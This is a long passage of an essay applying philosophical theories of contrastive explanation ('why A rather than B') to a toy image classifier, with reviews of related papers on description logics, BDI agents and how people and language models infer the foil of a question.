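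Finding the shortest answer is also hard. For the versions that compare two cases or two whole classes, deciding whether an answer of a given length exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Roughly, a program must find a short answer and also check that it guarantees the label whatever values the omitted features take. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones, where a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Geibinger and colleagues proved the same result for simplified versions of the single-case problems, in which the parts of the answer are plain lists of features.

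They tried their program on three small decision trees, which classify things through a series of yes-or-no tests. One tree labelled an iris "versicolor" rather than "virginica" because its petals were at most 1.65 cm wide, and the shared context was a petal length between 2.45 and 4.75 cm. These cut-offs came from the tree, but a neural network has no such list, so someone would have to choose them.

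### Deciding what corresponds

Two recent papers use description logics, which sort things into categories, and each has to define "corresponding event" precisely. In *Can You Tell the Difference?*, Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) answer questions of the form "Why is *a* an instance of *C*, but *b* is not?" In their example, an employer interviews qualified people who have published in a journal. People count as qualified if they have funding or lead a research group. Alice got an interview and Bob didn't.

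Explaining the two outcomes separately can give mismatched answers, such as that Alice leads a group and Bob lacks funding. Koopmann and colleagues avoid this with a single pattern with blanks: a person published somewhere, that place is a journal, and the person has funding from someone. Alice's details fill all the blanks. Bob published at a conference and has no funder, so the pattern shows what the two share (both have published) and what Bob lacks. Two facts correspond if they fill the same place in the pattern.

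The definition needed further restrictions. Without them, "Alice was interviewed and Bob wasn't" would count as an explanation of why Alice was interviewed and Bob wasn't. One remedy is to cite only recorded facts, but this can mislead. Suppose that Alice is a professor and a nominee, that professors count as qualified, and that the records list Bob simply as qualified. If only recorded facts count, Bob seems not to have gotten a job offer because he was neither a professor nor a nominee. If inferred facts count too, we can see that he only needed a nomination. Explaining a neural network's output raises the same question, since we can cite either the pixels or the activations computed from them.

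The missing facts may also contradict something known about the foil. Bob would have qualified if he had led a group, but he is a postdoc, and in this example postdocs can't lead groups. Koopmann and colleagues list such conflicts as part of the explanation. An answer that avoids conflicts may not show the most shared ground, and avoiding them can require inventing exponentially many people or things. In the simplest logics, making sure that the difference contains nothing unnecessary is much easier.

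*Rethinking Explanations* argues that the difference condition alone may not be enough. In its example, a company hires qualified AI experts, and publishing on an AI topic makes someone an expert. Alice publishes in machine learning and gets the job, while Bob publishes in mathematics and doesn't. Bob would have got the job if mathematics had counted as an AI topic. A literal translation of Lipton's rule gives the reasons for hiring Alice plus the missing fact "mathematics is an AI topic". It leaves out the fact that Bob publishes in mathematics, which is needed to connect the missing fact to him.

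The paper therefore also requires an explanation to separate what is true of the foil's case from what would have to be true, and to remove facts that are alike. Simple subtraction can't remove them, because "Alice is qualified" and "Bob is qualified" are different sentences. Instead, the paper replaces "Alice" with "Bob" in each fact about Alice and checks whether the result is also known. This removes the shared qualification, and one remaining answer is that Alice publishes in machine learning and Bob doesn't. The mathematics example is a good objection to using Lipton's condition as a recipe for a complete answer, but a weaker objection to using it as a test of which causes matter.

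The same renaming method also covers questions about one individual and two categories, such as why Bob is a theorist rather than an AI expert. These are closer to "why crow rather than magpie?", but they are harder. In the simplest logic the paper considers, a program can quickly turn the reasons for hiring Alice into a contrast with Bob, but with two categories, deciding whether there is an explanation within a given size is NP-complete. The prototype handles only contrasts between individuals. On 41 collections of real data, the reasons for the fact and the foil shared on average only 13.5% of their statements about individuals, even though the program selected related pairs, so Lipton's "largely similar history" was mostly missing.

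### Dropping what the fact and foil share

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, treats the foil as a filter on an ordinary explanation. BDI agents are programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee from the staff kitchen, which requires a staff card, and fetches its own card. Asked simply why it did that, it gives six factors:

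- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, who has a coffee machine in her office, was out.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

If the question is why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the filter leaves only two reasons, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The agent's plans form a tree, and the filter removes most of what lies above the point where the two actions branch. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock left people to choose a branching point by judgement, but here the tree supplies it. A neural network's layers contain no comparable point where "crow" and "magpie" separate.

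Removing shared factors can give a different result from applying Lipton's condition. In Winikoff's example, a colleague's card was also available, which seems to correspond to the agent's having its own card, just as an invitation from Oxford would correspond to the one from Monash. If so, Lipton's condition would leave only the preference. Winikoff's filter keeps both the preference and the agent's card, because it removes only factors that belong to both branches, and each card belongs to only one.

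If the questioner doesn't name a foil, Winikoff's method considers every action the agent could have taken instead and keeps any factor that helps to explain the choice over at least one of them. In a study, Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred contrastive answers and trusted the system more when given them. But there was no clear benefit from giving explanations, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

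## Is "why A rather than B" only "why A and not B"?

Winikoff's filter starts from an ordinary explanation and removes what the fact and the foil share. Several philosophers go further and deny that contrastive explanation is a separate kind of explanation. On the simplest version of their view, "Why crow rather than magpie?" is a request for an ordinary explanation of both that the classifier output "crow" and that it did not output "magpie". If that is right, the difference condition is at most advice about which ordinary causes to mention.

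### Explaining both halves

Dennis Temple proposed this reduction in reply to Bas van Fraassen and Alan Garfinkel, who held that "Why P?" really means "Why P rather than Q?". On the older reading, a why-question is about a single proposition. In *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (1988), Temple argued that the two readings can and should be treated as equivalent, with "P and not Q" as the single proposition. If there are more alternatives, we join P to the denial of each, according to the teaching notes *Some Reduction Theorems on "Why?" Questions*. "Why crow rather than magpie or emu?" becomes "Why crow, and not magpie, and not emu?"

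Temple's readers disagree about what it takes to explain such a conjunction. John Carroll defended a view similar to Temple's in 1997, and Gijsbers takes both to mean that we explain each half separately. Lipton cites Temple for the exclusion model, in which only P needs explaining. David-Hillel Ruben, who also wanted to do without contrastive facts, treats the conjunction as a single fact of a special type.

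Ruben's *Explaining Explanation* (1990) gives two good reasons why explaining "A rather than B" takes more than explaining A and explaining not-B. One is that the two explanations may be unrelated. If we explain why snow is white and why grass is not red, we still have not explained why snow is white rather than grass being red.

It isn't always necessary either. Few people with syphilis develop paresis, so Smith's syphilis arguably doesn't explain why he developed paresis, but it does explain why he rather than Jones did. Ruben concludes that the "and" in "explain P and not Q" doesn't work like an ordinary "and". He suspects that we understand the phrase only because we already understand "explain P rather than Q", which is what we were trying to analyse. The objection is damaging, especially from someone who shares Temple's aim.

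For the crow photo, an explanation of "crow" would list what went into its logit of 7, and an explanation of "not magpie" would list what went into magpie's 2.5. But 2.5 isn't a low score in itself, since magpie would have won with it if crow had scored 2. We can't explain "not magpie" without mentioning crow's score, so the two explanations aren't separate. Even someone with both lists would still have to subtract one from the other to find that the feathers cancel.

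### One explanation for every foil

Sober has a different objection, which applies when exactly one of three or more outcomes must occur. The crow classifier always outputs exactly one of "crow", "magpie" and "emu". Since "crow" already excludes the other two, "crow and not magpie" and "crow and not emu" are both equivalent to "crow". If explaining the contrast is explaining the conjunction, a single explanation of "crow" answers both "why crow rather than magpie?" and "why crow rather than emu?"

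Sober's bank robber shows that "why A rather than B" isn't only "why A and not B". The money explains why he chose the bank over the candy store, but he may have chosen it over a bar because bar owners keep weapons and are willing to use them. The crow photo also needs a different answer for each foil. The feathers don't help separate crow from magpie, but they account for two fifths of crow's lead over emu.

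A defender of Temple could reject Sober's assumption that whatever explains "crow" also explains any statement equivalent to it. Ruben explicitly declines to assume this about explanation in general. But the defender would then have to say how explaining "crow and not magpie" differs from explaining "crow", when the two are true in exactly the same runs. The only apparent difference is that the first involves a comparison with magpie.

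An explanation that can't distinguish between foils does no harm when a classifier has only two classes. A classifier that must call a film review positive or negative, for example, has only one possible foil.

### Eclipse

Ruben added the missing connection. In his 1987 version, as Gijsbers reports it, "P rather than Q" means that P occurred and that its occurring "eclipsed" Q's occurring. In his 1990 book, "eclipses" means "causally or physically prevents", and in many cases we explain why P rather than Q by explaining how or why P prevented Q.

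Ruben's example is a stone that was in London rather than Boston late one evening. Explaining why it was in London isn't quite enough, because that leaves open that it could have been in both cities during the evening. We have to add that being in London prevented it from being in Boston during that time. Ruben admits that this extra information is often trivial.

This describes the crow classifier well, since it outputs only its top class. If we force crow's logit down to −10 and change nothing else, the network outputs "magpie", so crow's higher score had prevented that output.

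The same test gives a different result for emu. With crow removed, the network still doesn't output "emu", because magpie's 2.5 is higher than emu's 2. "Crow" excludes "emu" just as being in London excludes being in Boston, even for a stone that would otherwise have been in Paris. So if crow eclipsed emu, "eclipse" can only mean that the two outputs were incompatible and the network output "crow".

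On that reading, though, eclipse has the fault that Lipton found in the exclusion model: the answer is the same for every foil.

Ruben's wording allows a better account because it asks how or why P prevented Q. The network's arithmetic answers that question differently for each foil, since the feathers helped crow beat emu but did not help it beat magpie. This goes well beyond the stone example, but it fits Ruben's aim of replacing contrastive facts with ordinary ones, which may be relational. "Crow's logit was 4.5 higher than magpie's" is a relational fact stated without "rather than".

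It also does not matter to Ruben that the foil tells us which of these facts to explain. He says he does not dispute Lewis's view that a contrast indicates which part of a full answer the questioner wants. Of the reductions considered so far, this one seems to me the most successful for a classifier with a single output, because it gives up the idea that "crow" and "not magpie" are two things to explain.

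### Labels that don't compete

Eclipse fails when the classifier scores its labels independently. Subtracting 3 from every logit gives 4 for crow, −0.5 for magpie and −1 for emu, and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. With independent sigmoid scores and a cut-off of 0.5, the labels score about 0.98, 0.38 and 0.27, so the network outputs only "crow".

A user would see the same word on the screen, but crow's score isn't what kept the network from outputting magpie. If we force crow's logit down to −10, magpie's score stays at 0.38 and the network outputs nothing. The table compares the two designs.

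| Change to the run | Single-label network outputs | Independent-label network outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Crow | Crow |
| Crow's logit forced to −10 | Magpie | No label |
| Black belly set to 0 | Crow and magpie tie | Crow and magpie |
| Feathers set to 0 | Crow | Crow exactly at the cut-off |

With independent labels, magpie is a compatible foil, like Jones's paresis. Lipton used the paresis case against Ruben, and Ruben accepted that eclipse doesn't cover it. He added another analysis for such cases, in which a circumstance causally necessary for P was absent from the circumstances that led to Q not happening. This is close to Lipton's condition, but Ruben doesn't mind, because "Smith had syphilis and Jones did not" also states a fact without using "rather than".

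The addition doesn't help much here. Both labels depend on the same activations from the same photo, so no activation was present for crow and absent for magpie. The difference was that crow's logit was above 0 and magpie's wasn't, but citing this almost repeats that the network output crow and not magpie.

Temple's plan works better for this design than for the original one. The network output "crow" because the feathers and the black belly added 7 points, more than the 3 subtracted. It did not output "magpie" because the black belly took away 1.5 of the 4 points the feathers added. Neither explanation mentions the other label's score. Without the black belly, the network would have output both labels.

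Sober's objection doesn't apply either. Three independent labels allow eight possible outputs, from none to all three, so "crow and not magpie" is a stronger claim than "crow". "Not emu" also has its own explanation, because the feathers added only 2 points to the emu score and nothing else raised it.

Temple's answer still contains more than the questioner needs. The feathers helped raise the score for "crow" above the cut-off, so they belong in the explanation of "crow", but they raised the score for "magpie" by the same amount. If the questioner wants to know what separated the two labels, mentioning the feathers doesn't help.

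### A taste for contemporary plays

In Lipton's best argument against all these reductions, he goes to see *Jumpers*, a contemporary play, on an evening when *Candide* is also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he goes to *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he goes to *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he goes out at all. If so, "P rather than Q" can be easier to explain than P, and explaining the contrast can't require explaining P. The example involves choice, a kind of case Ruben had not discussed.

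We explain choices by preferences all the time, so it would be odd to deny that the preference explains the contrast. Carroll accepted that it does. According to Gijsbers, he replied that the preference also explains why Lipton went to *Jumpers*, and that denying this would be implausible.

Gijsbers thinks Carroll is wrong, because a preference only ranks options. Someone may dislike contemporary plays and loathe older ones. To a friend who knows this, "I prefer contemporary plays" doesn't answer "Why did you go to *Jumpers*?", but it does answer "Why did you go to *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*?" In a later example from Gijsbers, a man keeps sticking a knife into his hand and, when asked why, says that putting the hand in a fire would hurt more. That might explain why he chose the knife over the fire, but not why he is stabbing himself.

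The same situation arises in the classifier with a photo of a bird that has only a trace of black on its belly. Let the activations be (2, 0.1, 0). Crow scores 4.2, magpie 3.9 and emu 2, so the network outputs "crow". The feathers supply 2 of the 2.2 points by which crow leads emu, so they are nearly the whole answer to "Why crow rather than emu?". Carroll's reply would commit him to saying that they also explain why the network output "crow". But the feathers raised magpie's score by just as much. Crow's 0.3-point lead over magpie came from the trace of black, and without it the two would have tied.

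Carroll can still defend his view by asking less of an explanation. If any information about an event's causes counts, as Lewis held, then the feathers do explain "crow" a little, because they are among its causes. The knife example is harder to defend this way, and the weaker standard has a serious drawback in any case, since nearly everything the network computed would then explain "crow". Gijsbers prefers to distinguish giving explanatorily relevant information from explaining, which seems more useful for a network, where such information is unlimited and easy to get.

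Lipton also thought that a contrast can be harder to explain than the fact alone. "I was in the mood for a philosophical play" might explain why he went to *Jumpers*, but not why he went there rather than to *Candide*, which is philosophical too. Gijsbers rejects this example because, he says, if another philosophical play was on, the mood didn't explain the choice of *Jumpers* in the first place. By the same reasoning, feathers never explained "crow" on the original photo, even to someone who hadn't mentioned magpies. The example is not much of a problem for Temple and Carroll, since two things should take more explaining than one. Cases where the contrast is easier to explain than the fact alone are a problem for them.

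An obvious repair is to let the person answering assume that Lipton went to one of the two plays. This is the idea behind Christopher Hitchcock's account.

### Does "why crow?" carry a foil?

Van Fraassen and Garfinkel would reverse the reduction, because they think the plain question "why A?" is incomplete until a contrast is given. Their favourite example is Willy Sutton. When a priest asked him why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that he did it because that was where the money was. This explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest presumably wondered why he robbed at all.

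Ruben instead takes the priest to be asking why Sutton robbed, a question that needs no contrast. We can write it as "Why did he rob rather than not rob?", but Ruben calls "P rather than not-P" "a tedious pleonasm" for P. In another of his examples, which has no evident contrast, Carl is a good philosopher because he had excellent training under great teachers. His training explains this whether or not anyone is comparing Carl with Hans, or philosophy with carpentry.

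In his 2011 thesis, Gijsbers read "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?" so that all explanations would have the same form. By 2018 he thought this looked ad hoc, because "P or not-P" is true whatever happens and so narrows nothing down. He imagines someone who asks why there is a green flame here and rejects every suggested contrast, such as why the flame is green and not red, or why there is a flame and not just cool air. He argues that this person is asking for everything that made a difference to there being a green flame here, which people seldom want.

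The meaning of the plain question "Why crow?" again depends on how the network chooses its output. If it outputs only the top class, crow's logit of 7 explains nothing on its own, because subtracting 3 from every logit would leave the output unchanged. The network chose "crow" because 7 was higher than the rivals' logits of 2.5 and 2, so any adequate answer involves the rivals. Wang and Wang's method takes them into account, which is why it gives the feathers some credit.

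This doesn't refute Ruben. The comparison comes from the rule that the label with the highest score is output, whether or not the questioner has a rival in mind. Adding "rather than not crow" to the question changes nothing. With independent labels, the classifier doesn't compare a label's score with a rival's. "Crow" was output because its logit was 4 points above the cut-off, and this explanation is no more contrastive than the explanation of Carl's ability.

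Whether the *questioner* has a foil in mind is a psychological question. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people guess what that foil is, using five short scenarios in three versions each. In one, Sally opens a window in a hot room, and someone asks why. The question might mean why Sally, and not Frank, opened it, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

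The 200 participants, recruited online in the United States, each read all 15 texts and chose among three options every time. They were split into four groups of about 50:

- One group chose what the questioner meant.
- Another, not told what had happened, chose what could happen next.
- A third learned what had happened and chose the alternative closest to it.
- The last group also learned what had happened, and chose what could have happened instead.

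Besch and Gerstenberg then compared the percentages for each of the 45 options. People's guesses about what the questioner meant correlated at 0.82 with judgments of what could have happened instead, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. Judgments of what could have happened instead accounted for about 67% of the variation in the guesses, roughly twice as much as either of the other measures. People seem to work out the foil after the event, from what might have surprised the person asking. The measures overlap a good deal, though, since the judgments made before and after the event correlated at 0.86.

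They gave the same task to four language models, sampling each answer 50 times. The table shows how often each model's most frequent choice of meaning matched the participants', and how much of the variation in its choices was explained by its own judgments of what could have happened instead.

| Model | Matches with people, out of 15 | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 | 31% |
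| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 3% |

Guessing at random among three options would give about 5 matches, so the two small models did little or no better than chance. The two larger models often agreed with people, but their choices were less closely tied to their own judgments of the alternatives. The newest of the four, GPT-5.2, dates from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

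The study can't settle the dispute between Ruben and van Fraassen, because participants had to choose a contrast. The options sometimes included "the action didn't happen" but never "no contrast in particular". The study does show that when people have to choose a contrast, their choices follow a pattern that someone answering a why-question could use.

That pattern may be hard to use for a classifier, because participants were told to assume that the questioner knew what they knew, whereas a network's user has seen the photo but not the scores. The text-editing method of Ross and colleagues used the classifier's second most likely label as the foil, which for the crow photo would be magpie. A user who took the bird for an emu would then hear only about its black belly, not its feathers.

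## Does the contrast disappear once we assume the output was A or B?

To explain why the network output "crow" rather than "magpie", we could assume that it output one of the two and then give an ordinary explanation of "crow". Christopher Hitchcock's account of contrast works this way.

He developed it in an argument about chance. Many philosophers accept that we can explain a chance event, such as the decay of a radioactive atom, but some of them deny that we can explain why that event happened rather than another. Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, called this "an untenable compromise". In his view, if we can explain chance events at all, we can also explain them contrastively.

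### An ordinary explanation with one more assumption

On Hitchcock's view, a factor X helps to explain an event if the event's probability given X and the background knowledge differs from its probability given the background knowledge alone. A contrastive question adds one item to the background, that either the fact or the foil happened. Sober quotes the resulting condition, which in this report's terms makes X relevant to "why the fact rather than the foil?" when

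Pr(fact, given X, the background, and fact or foil) ≠ Pr(fact, given the background, and fact or foil)

The "or" means A or B, but not both. This is a reduction in the sense that the test for relevance stays the same and only the background changes.

The extra assumption handles Lipton's theatre example. Suppose people with no strong tastes go to *Jumpers* on 10% of evenings, to *Candide* on another 10%, and otherwise stay at home. Someone who dislikes contemporary plays and loathes older ones goes to *Jumpers* on 4% of evenings and to *Candide* on 1%. His tastes make him less likely to go to *Jumpers*, so they hardly explain why he went. But if we assume that he went to one of the two plays, his tastes raise the probability of *Jumpers* from 50% to 80%. So they can explain the contrast without explaining the fact, which Temple and Carroll could not allow.

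Gijsbers points out that we can use this idea without accepting Hitchcock's theory of explanation. If explaining an event means listing everything that made a difference to it, then explaining a contrast means listing only what made the difference between the fact and the foil.

### The other classes cancel

For a softmax classifier, the assumption has a simple mathematical effect. The probability of "crow", given "crow or magpie", is crow's probability divided by the sum of the two, the same share that Jacovi and colleagues tracked. Softmax divides both by the same total, which therefore cancels:

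e^7 / (e^7 + e^2.5) = 1 / (1 + e^−(7 − 2.5)) ≈ 0.989

In general, the result is 1 / (1 + e^−(logit difference)). The emu's logit has dropped out, as would the logits of any number of other classes. The table shows how removing a unit affects crow's probability under different assumptions.

| Change to the crow photo | Nothing assumed | Given crow or magpie | Given crow or emu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.993 |
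| Feathers set to 0 | 0.943 | 0.989 | 0.953 |
| Black belly set to 0 | 0.468 | 0.5 | 0.881 |

Feathers are relevant to "why crow rather than emu?" but not to "why crow rather than magpie?". The formula's value always rises with the logit difference, so a unit passes Hitchcock's test exactly when removing it changes that difference. His account of chance events therefore leads to the same quantity as the unequal-influence reading.

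If we don't assume the output was A or B, whether a feature makes a class more probable depends on every class. *ECSEL* (2026), which presents a classifier built from equations, derives this. A feature raises a class's probability only if it raises that class's logit by more than the average for all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a feature has weights of 1 for crow, 0 for magpie and 3 for emu, and the current probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. This average is 1.3, which is more than crow's 1, so strengthening the feature makes "crow" less probable. The feature still favours crow over magpie, much as the theatre-hater's tastes favoured *Jumpers* over *Candide*.

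*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) applies a similar restriction to image networks. The researchers first tried to explain the class "Alaskan Malamute" on its own, but the network gave the resulting pictures an average probability of only 0.14 for that class, against 0.37 for "Eskimo Dog" and 0.16 for "Siberian Husky". They got a better explanation by training a small classifier to separate activations typical of malamutes from those typical of huskies. Its last step is a sigmoid, which has the same form as the formula above. But the network already contains a two-class classifier of this kind, whose weights are the malamute weights minus the husky weights. A newly trained classifier may have a different decision boundary, and would then explain a slightly different decision.

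The formula also covers networks that score labels independently, if we treat each sigmoid score as the chance of outputting that label. With logits of 4 for crow and −0.5 for magpie, the chance of "crow" without "magpie" is 0.982 × 0.622, or about 0.611, and the chance of "magpie" without "crow" is 0.018 × 0.378, or about 0.0068. Given that exactly one of the two labels appears, the probability that it is "crow" is again 0.989. Temple's answer for this design kept the feathers because they helped crow pass the cut-off, but Hitchcock's assumption removes them because they raise both logits equally.

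### Which probability?

Hitchcock's condition, like Sober's, has trouble with a classifier that always outputs its top class. Once the background includes the photo and the weights, nothing else is relevant to the output, so we have to leave something out of the background.

If we treat the softmax values as chances and leave out how the network chooses its label, we explain the scores and not the label. These values measure how far crow's score is ahead of magpie's. If the black-belly activation were 0.2 instead of 1.5, crow's probability against magpie would fall from 0.989 to 0.646, but the network would still output "crow" every time.

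We could instead leave out the photo and use frequencies. Suppose the network labels 50 photos "crow" and 50 "magpie". Suppose also that the photographers got closer to the crows, so 40 of the crow photos and 10 of the magpie photos show feathers clearly. Among these 100 photos, clear feathers raise the probability of "crow" from 0.5 to 0.8. Clear feathers therefore pass Hitchcock's test, even though the network gives them no weight in choosing between the two labels.

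A standard remedy is to look for a factor that "screens off" another, meaning that once we know the first, the second makes no difference to the probability. Screening off is central to Hitchcock's *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims* (1996), which gives a single account of contrast in causal claims and in why-questions. Here the belly activations screen off the feathers, because they determine whether crow scores higher than magpie. But we can check this only if we know which activations to hold fixed, which requires causal knowledge of the network as well as frequencies.

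### A white patch that counts as relevant

Now suppose the crow has a small white patch, and the activations are (2, 1.5, 0.5). The logits are 6.5 for crow, 3.5 for magpie and 2 for emu. Crow's lead over magpie falls from the original 4.5 to 3, and its probability, given that the output is crow or magpie, falls from 0.989 to 0.953. The patch changed this probability, so by Hitchcock's condition it is relevant to "why crow rather than magpie?". But the patch made magpie more likely, so "because its belly was partly white" would be a bizarre answer.

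Sober objects that the condition treats the fact and the foil alike. Given that one of them happened, their probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Anything relevant to "why crow rather than magpie?" would be just as relevant to "why magpie rather than crow?" if the network had output "magpie". Sober thinks an explanation of a contrast has to cite some difference between the fact and the foil other than that one happened and the other didn't.

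Hitchcock was careful to say that such a factor is *relevant* to the question, which is weaker than saying that it answers it. Knowing about the white patch does help someone understand how close the decision was, and Lipton left open whether an answer should mention differences that favoured the foil. But Sober quotes a later passage in which Hitchcock says that to explain a contrast is to provide relevant information of this kind, and the objection applies to that claim.

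An easy repair is to require that X *raise* the probability of the fact. The white patch then fails the condition, while the black belly still meets it. For a network that always outputs its top class, the repaired condition gives sensible results for single units. Sober would still reject it, for reasons that matter more when the output is random.

### Does the question tell us what to assume?

Sober also asks why we should assume "crow or magpie" in particular. Hitchcock's reason is that the question presupposes it. Sober replies that the question presupposes much more. He uses P. F. Strawson's idea that a statement presupposes whatever must be true for it to be either true or false. "Crow rather than magpie" presupposes that the network output "crow" and not "magpie", and hence everything that follows from this, including "crow or emu" and "crow, magpie or emu". It also presupposes "crow"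 itself, and if we assumed that, the probability of "crow" would be 1 and nothing would be relevant to it.

Whether a factor is relevant can depend on which outputs we assume were possible. Sober thanks William Roche for finding probabilities for which a factor is relevant under one assumption but not under a wider one. In the crow photo case, feathers make no difference given "crow or magpie", but given "crow, magpie or emu" they raise the probability of crow from 0.943 to 0.982.

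Sober is right that a question's presupposition need not be part of the test. One can ask why Willy Sutton robbed banks rather than candy stores without thinking those were his only options. For softmax, though, assuming that the output was crow or magpie gives the better answer, because feathers don't separate the two. The foil singles out this assumption, since someone who asked only "why crow?" would give us no reason to exclude the emu.

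Gijsbers made a related point in his 2011 thesis, against a version of Temple's theory amended in the same way. Someone answering a contrastive question may use "P or Q" without explaining it, unlike someone answering a plain question, and the theory doesn't explain why. Also, once we assume that one of the two happened, explaining P already explains why Q didn't happen, so there is no second explanation to add. Gijsbers considered this decisive against Temple. It is a weaker objection to Hitchcock, who never claimed to need two explanations, but his account still needs the foil to determine what to assume.

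### When the network draws its label

Language models often sample the next token from a probability distribution, and an image classifier could choose its label the same way, using its softmax values as the probabilities. If we repeatedly showed this classifier the original crow photo, it would output "crow" about 98% of the time and "magpie" about 1.1% of the time. When it outputs "magpie", can we explain why it chose that label rather than "crow"?

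Lewis thought not. Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, describes the dilemma Lewis faced. Quantum mechanics suggests that chance is everywhere, so we must either give up many ordinary explanations or change our idea of what chance is. Lewis avoided this choice by distinguishing plain questions from contrastive ones. A chance event has causes, and we can cite them to answer a plain "why?". But the other outcome would have had exactly the same causal history, so a contrastive answer has no difference to cite.

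For the plain question, Lewis favoured a model by the philosopher Peter Railton, in which we derive the event's chance from the laws and the circumstances and then add that the event happened. This suits the network well, because we can derive magpie's chance of 0.011 from the weights and the photo and then add that the network drew magpie.

Lewis said that the size of the chance doesn't matter. So on his view, if the network had drawn "crow", we still couldn't explain why it drew "crow" rather than "magpie". This is hard to accept when the black belly changed the odds from even to 90 to 1. Lewis could reply that the black belly explains why the odds were 90 to 1 rather than even, since that step doesn't involve chance.

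Hitchcock's condition allows explanations in both cases, but its symmetry is now a bigger problem. Given "crow or magpie", the black belly lowers magpie's probability from 0.5 to 0.011. Under the condition, this drop makes the black belly relevant to "why magpie rather than crow?"

The repaired condition excludes the black belly. But for the photo with the white patch, it implies that the patch explains why the network drew "magpie" rather than "crow", because the patch raised magpie's probability against crow from 0.011 to 0.047. Crow was still 20 times as probable. Sober objects that raising a probability isn't enough. Tossing a fair coin instead of one biased towards tails makes heads more likely, but if the coin lands heads, the choice of coin doesn't explain why it landed heads rather than tails.

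Sober's own condition avoids this, because it requires that whatever caused the fact and prevented the foil also make the fact more probable than the foil. "Magpie rather than crow" has no explanation on this view, because crow was far more probable. An unlikely outcome can still have a contrastive explanation. If you draw a green ball from an urn with 20% green balls and 80% red ones, the mixture doesn't explain why you drew green rather than red, but it does explain why you drew green rather than purple.

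Likewise, the feathers can explain why the network drew "magpie" rather than "emu". They raised magpie's probability very slightly and cut emu's from 0.047 to 0.007, which is below magpie's 0.011. The table compares the three views.

| Label drawn | Foil | Lewis: explains | Hitchcock: relevant | Sober: explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | Magpie | Nothing | Black belly | Black belly |
| Magpie | Crow | Nothing | Black belly | Nothing |
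| Magpie | Emu | Nothing | Feathers, black belly | Feathers |
| Emu | Magpie | Nothing | Feathers, black belly | Nothing |

Sober proves that when the possible outcomes all have different probabilities, a probabilistic theory explains every contrast only if the most likely outcome happens, and explains none if the least likely one does. A true deterministic theory explains every contrast. He suggests measuring how well a theory explains a contrast by subtracting the foil's probability from the fact's.

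That measure is a poor fit for a classifier. If a thousand other species together received 90% of the probability and the ratio of crow to magpie stayed the same, the difference would fall from 0.97 to about 0.10. For a network that always outputs its top class, the measure is always 1 − 0, even if the top class scored only slightly higher than the other.

### Same history, different roles

*The demand for contrastive explanations* (Elzein, 2018) discusses Hitchcock's reply to Lewis's argument from identical histories in connection with free will. Some philosophers hold that we aren't responsible for a choice unless something explains why we made it rather than another. If a choice is undetermined, the same reasons precede it whichever option the person chooses. Hitchcock replies that these reasons play different roles depending on the choice, because the reasons for the chosen option are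 the ones that cause it to be chosen.

The sampling network computes all three logits before the draw. On Hitchcock's reply, magpie's score is a cause of the output if the network draws "magpie", and crow's score is a cause if it draws "crow". But as Elzein notes, Lipton's difference condition rules out this reply. In a 1991 version, Lipton glossed a corresponding event as something related to Q as the cited cause is related to P. Crow's score fits this gloss, since it would have stood to "crow" as magpie's score stood to "magpie", and it was present even though the network drew "magpie". The gloss is the closest Lipton came to a definition, but it doesn't specify which relations count.

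Elzein also reports Hitchcock's view that what the questioner already knows can affect which events correspond. Someone who has never seen the photo learns a lot from "it had a black belly", but someone who knows every score before the draw learns nothing from that explanation, and only the draw is left to explain.

### The number behind the draw

To sample a class, a program commonly lays the classes' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number between 0 and 1, and outputs the class whose stretch contains that number. For the original crow photo, "crow" takes the stretch up to 0.982, "magpie" the stretch from there to 0.993, and "emu" the rest. Suppose the number is 0.985, so the network outputs "magpie".

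The number is a cause of the output, and together with the scores it determines the label. If we include it in the explanation, Sober's condition lets us explain why the network output "magpie" rather than "crow". Lewis's does too, because the number 0.985 would not have been part of the history of "crow". If a physical chance process produced the number, Lewis's verdict then applies to the number instead of the label, and nothing explains why it was 0.985 rather than 0.5. Most programs, however, compute such numbers by a fixed rule from a starting value called a seed, so no chance is involved.

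The number also satisfies the difference condition. If the network runs twice on the same photo, with 0.985 the first time and 0.5 the second, it outputs "magpie" and then "crow". Lipton said his model works smoothly with two actual instances, and the histories of these two match in everything but the number. Yet citing the number is useless to anyone who wants to know how the network processed the photo. The output for a given number also depends on the order in which the program lists the classes. If "magpie" came first on the line, its stretch would run from 0 to 0.011, and the same 0.985 would give "crow".

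If we hold the number fixed, the photo matters again. When the number is 0.97, the network outputs "crow" for the original photo. For the photo with the white patch, magpie's stretch runs from about 0.943 to 0.990, so the same number gives "magpie". In this case, the white patch made the difference between the labels, although "magpie" was still improbable.

Whether we should cite the number at all is a version of an older dispute. In his thesis, Gijsbers discusses Michael Strevens's example of a wheel with alternating red and black sections, whose spin speed determines where it stops. Out of 500 spins, between 200 and 300 end on red. Strevens holds that the best explanation cites the layout of the wheel and the probabilities, and that a list of all 500 speeds would be far worse. Gijsbers thinks scientists prefer the probabilities because they usually want to understand a general pattern,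 but he argues that the exact causes always explain more about the particular event.

His distinction applies to a network that samples its outputs. The probabilities explain why it output "magpie" about 11 times in 1,000 draws, but to explain why it did so this time, we also need the random number that determined the output.

### Pieces of a full explanation

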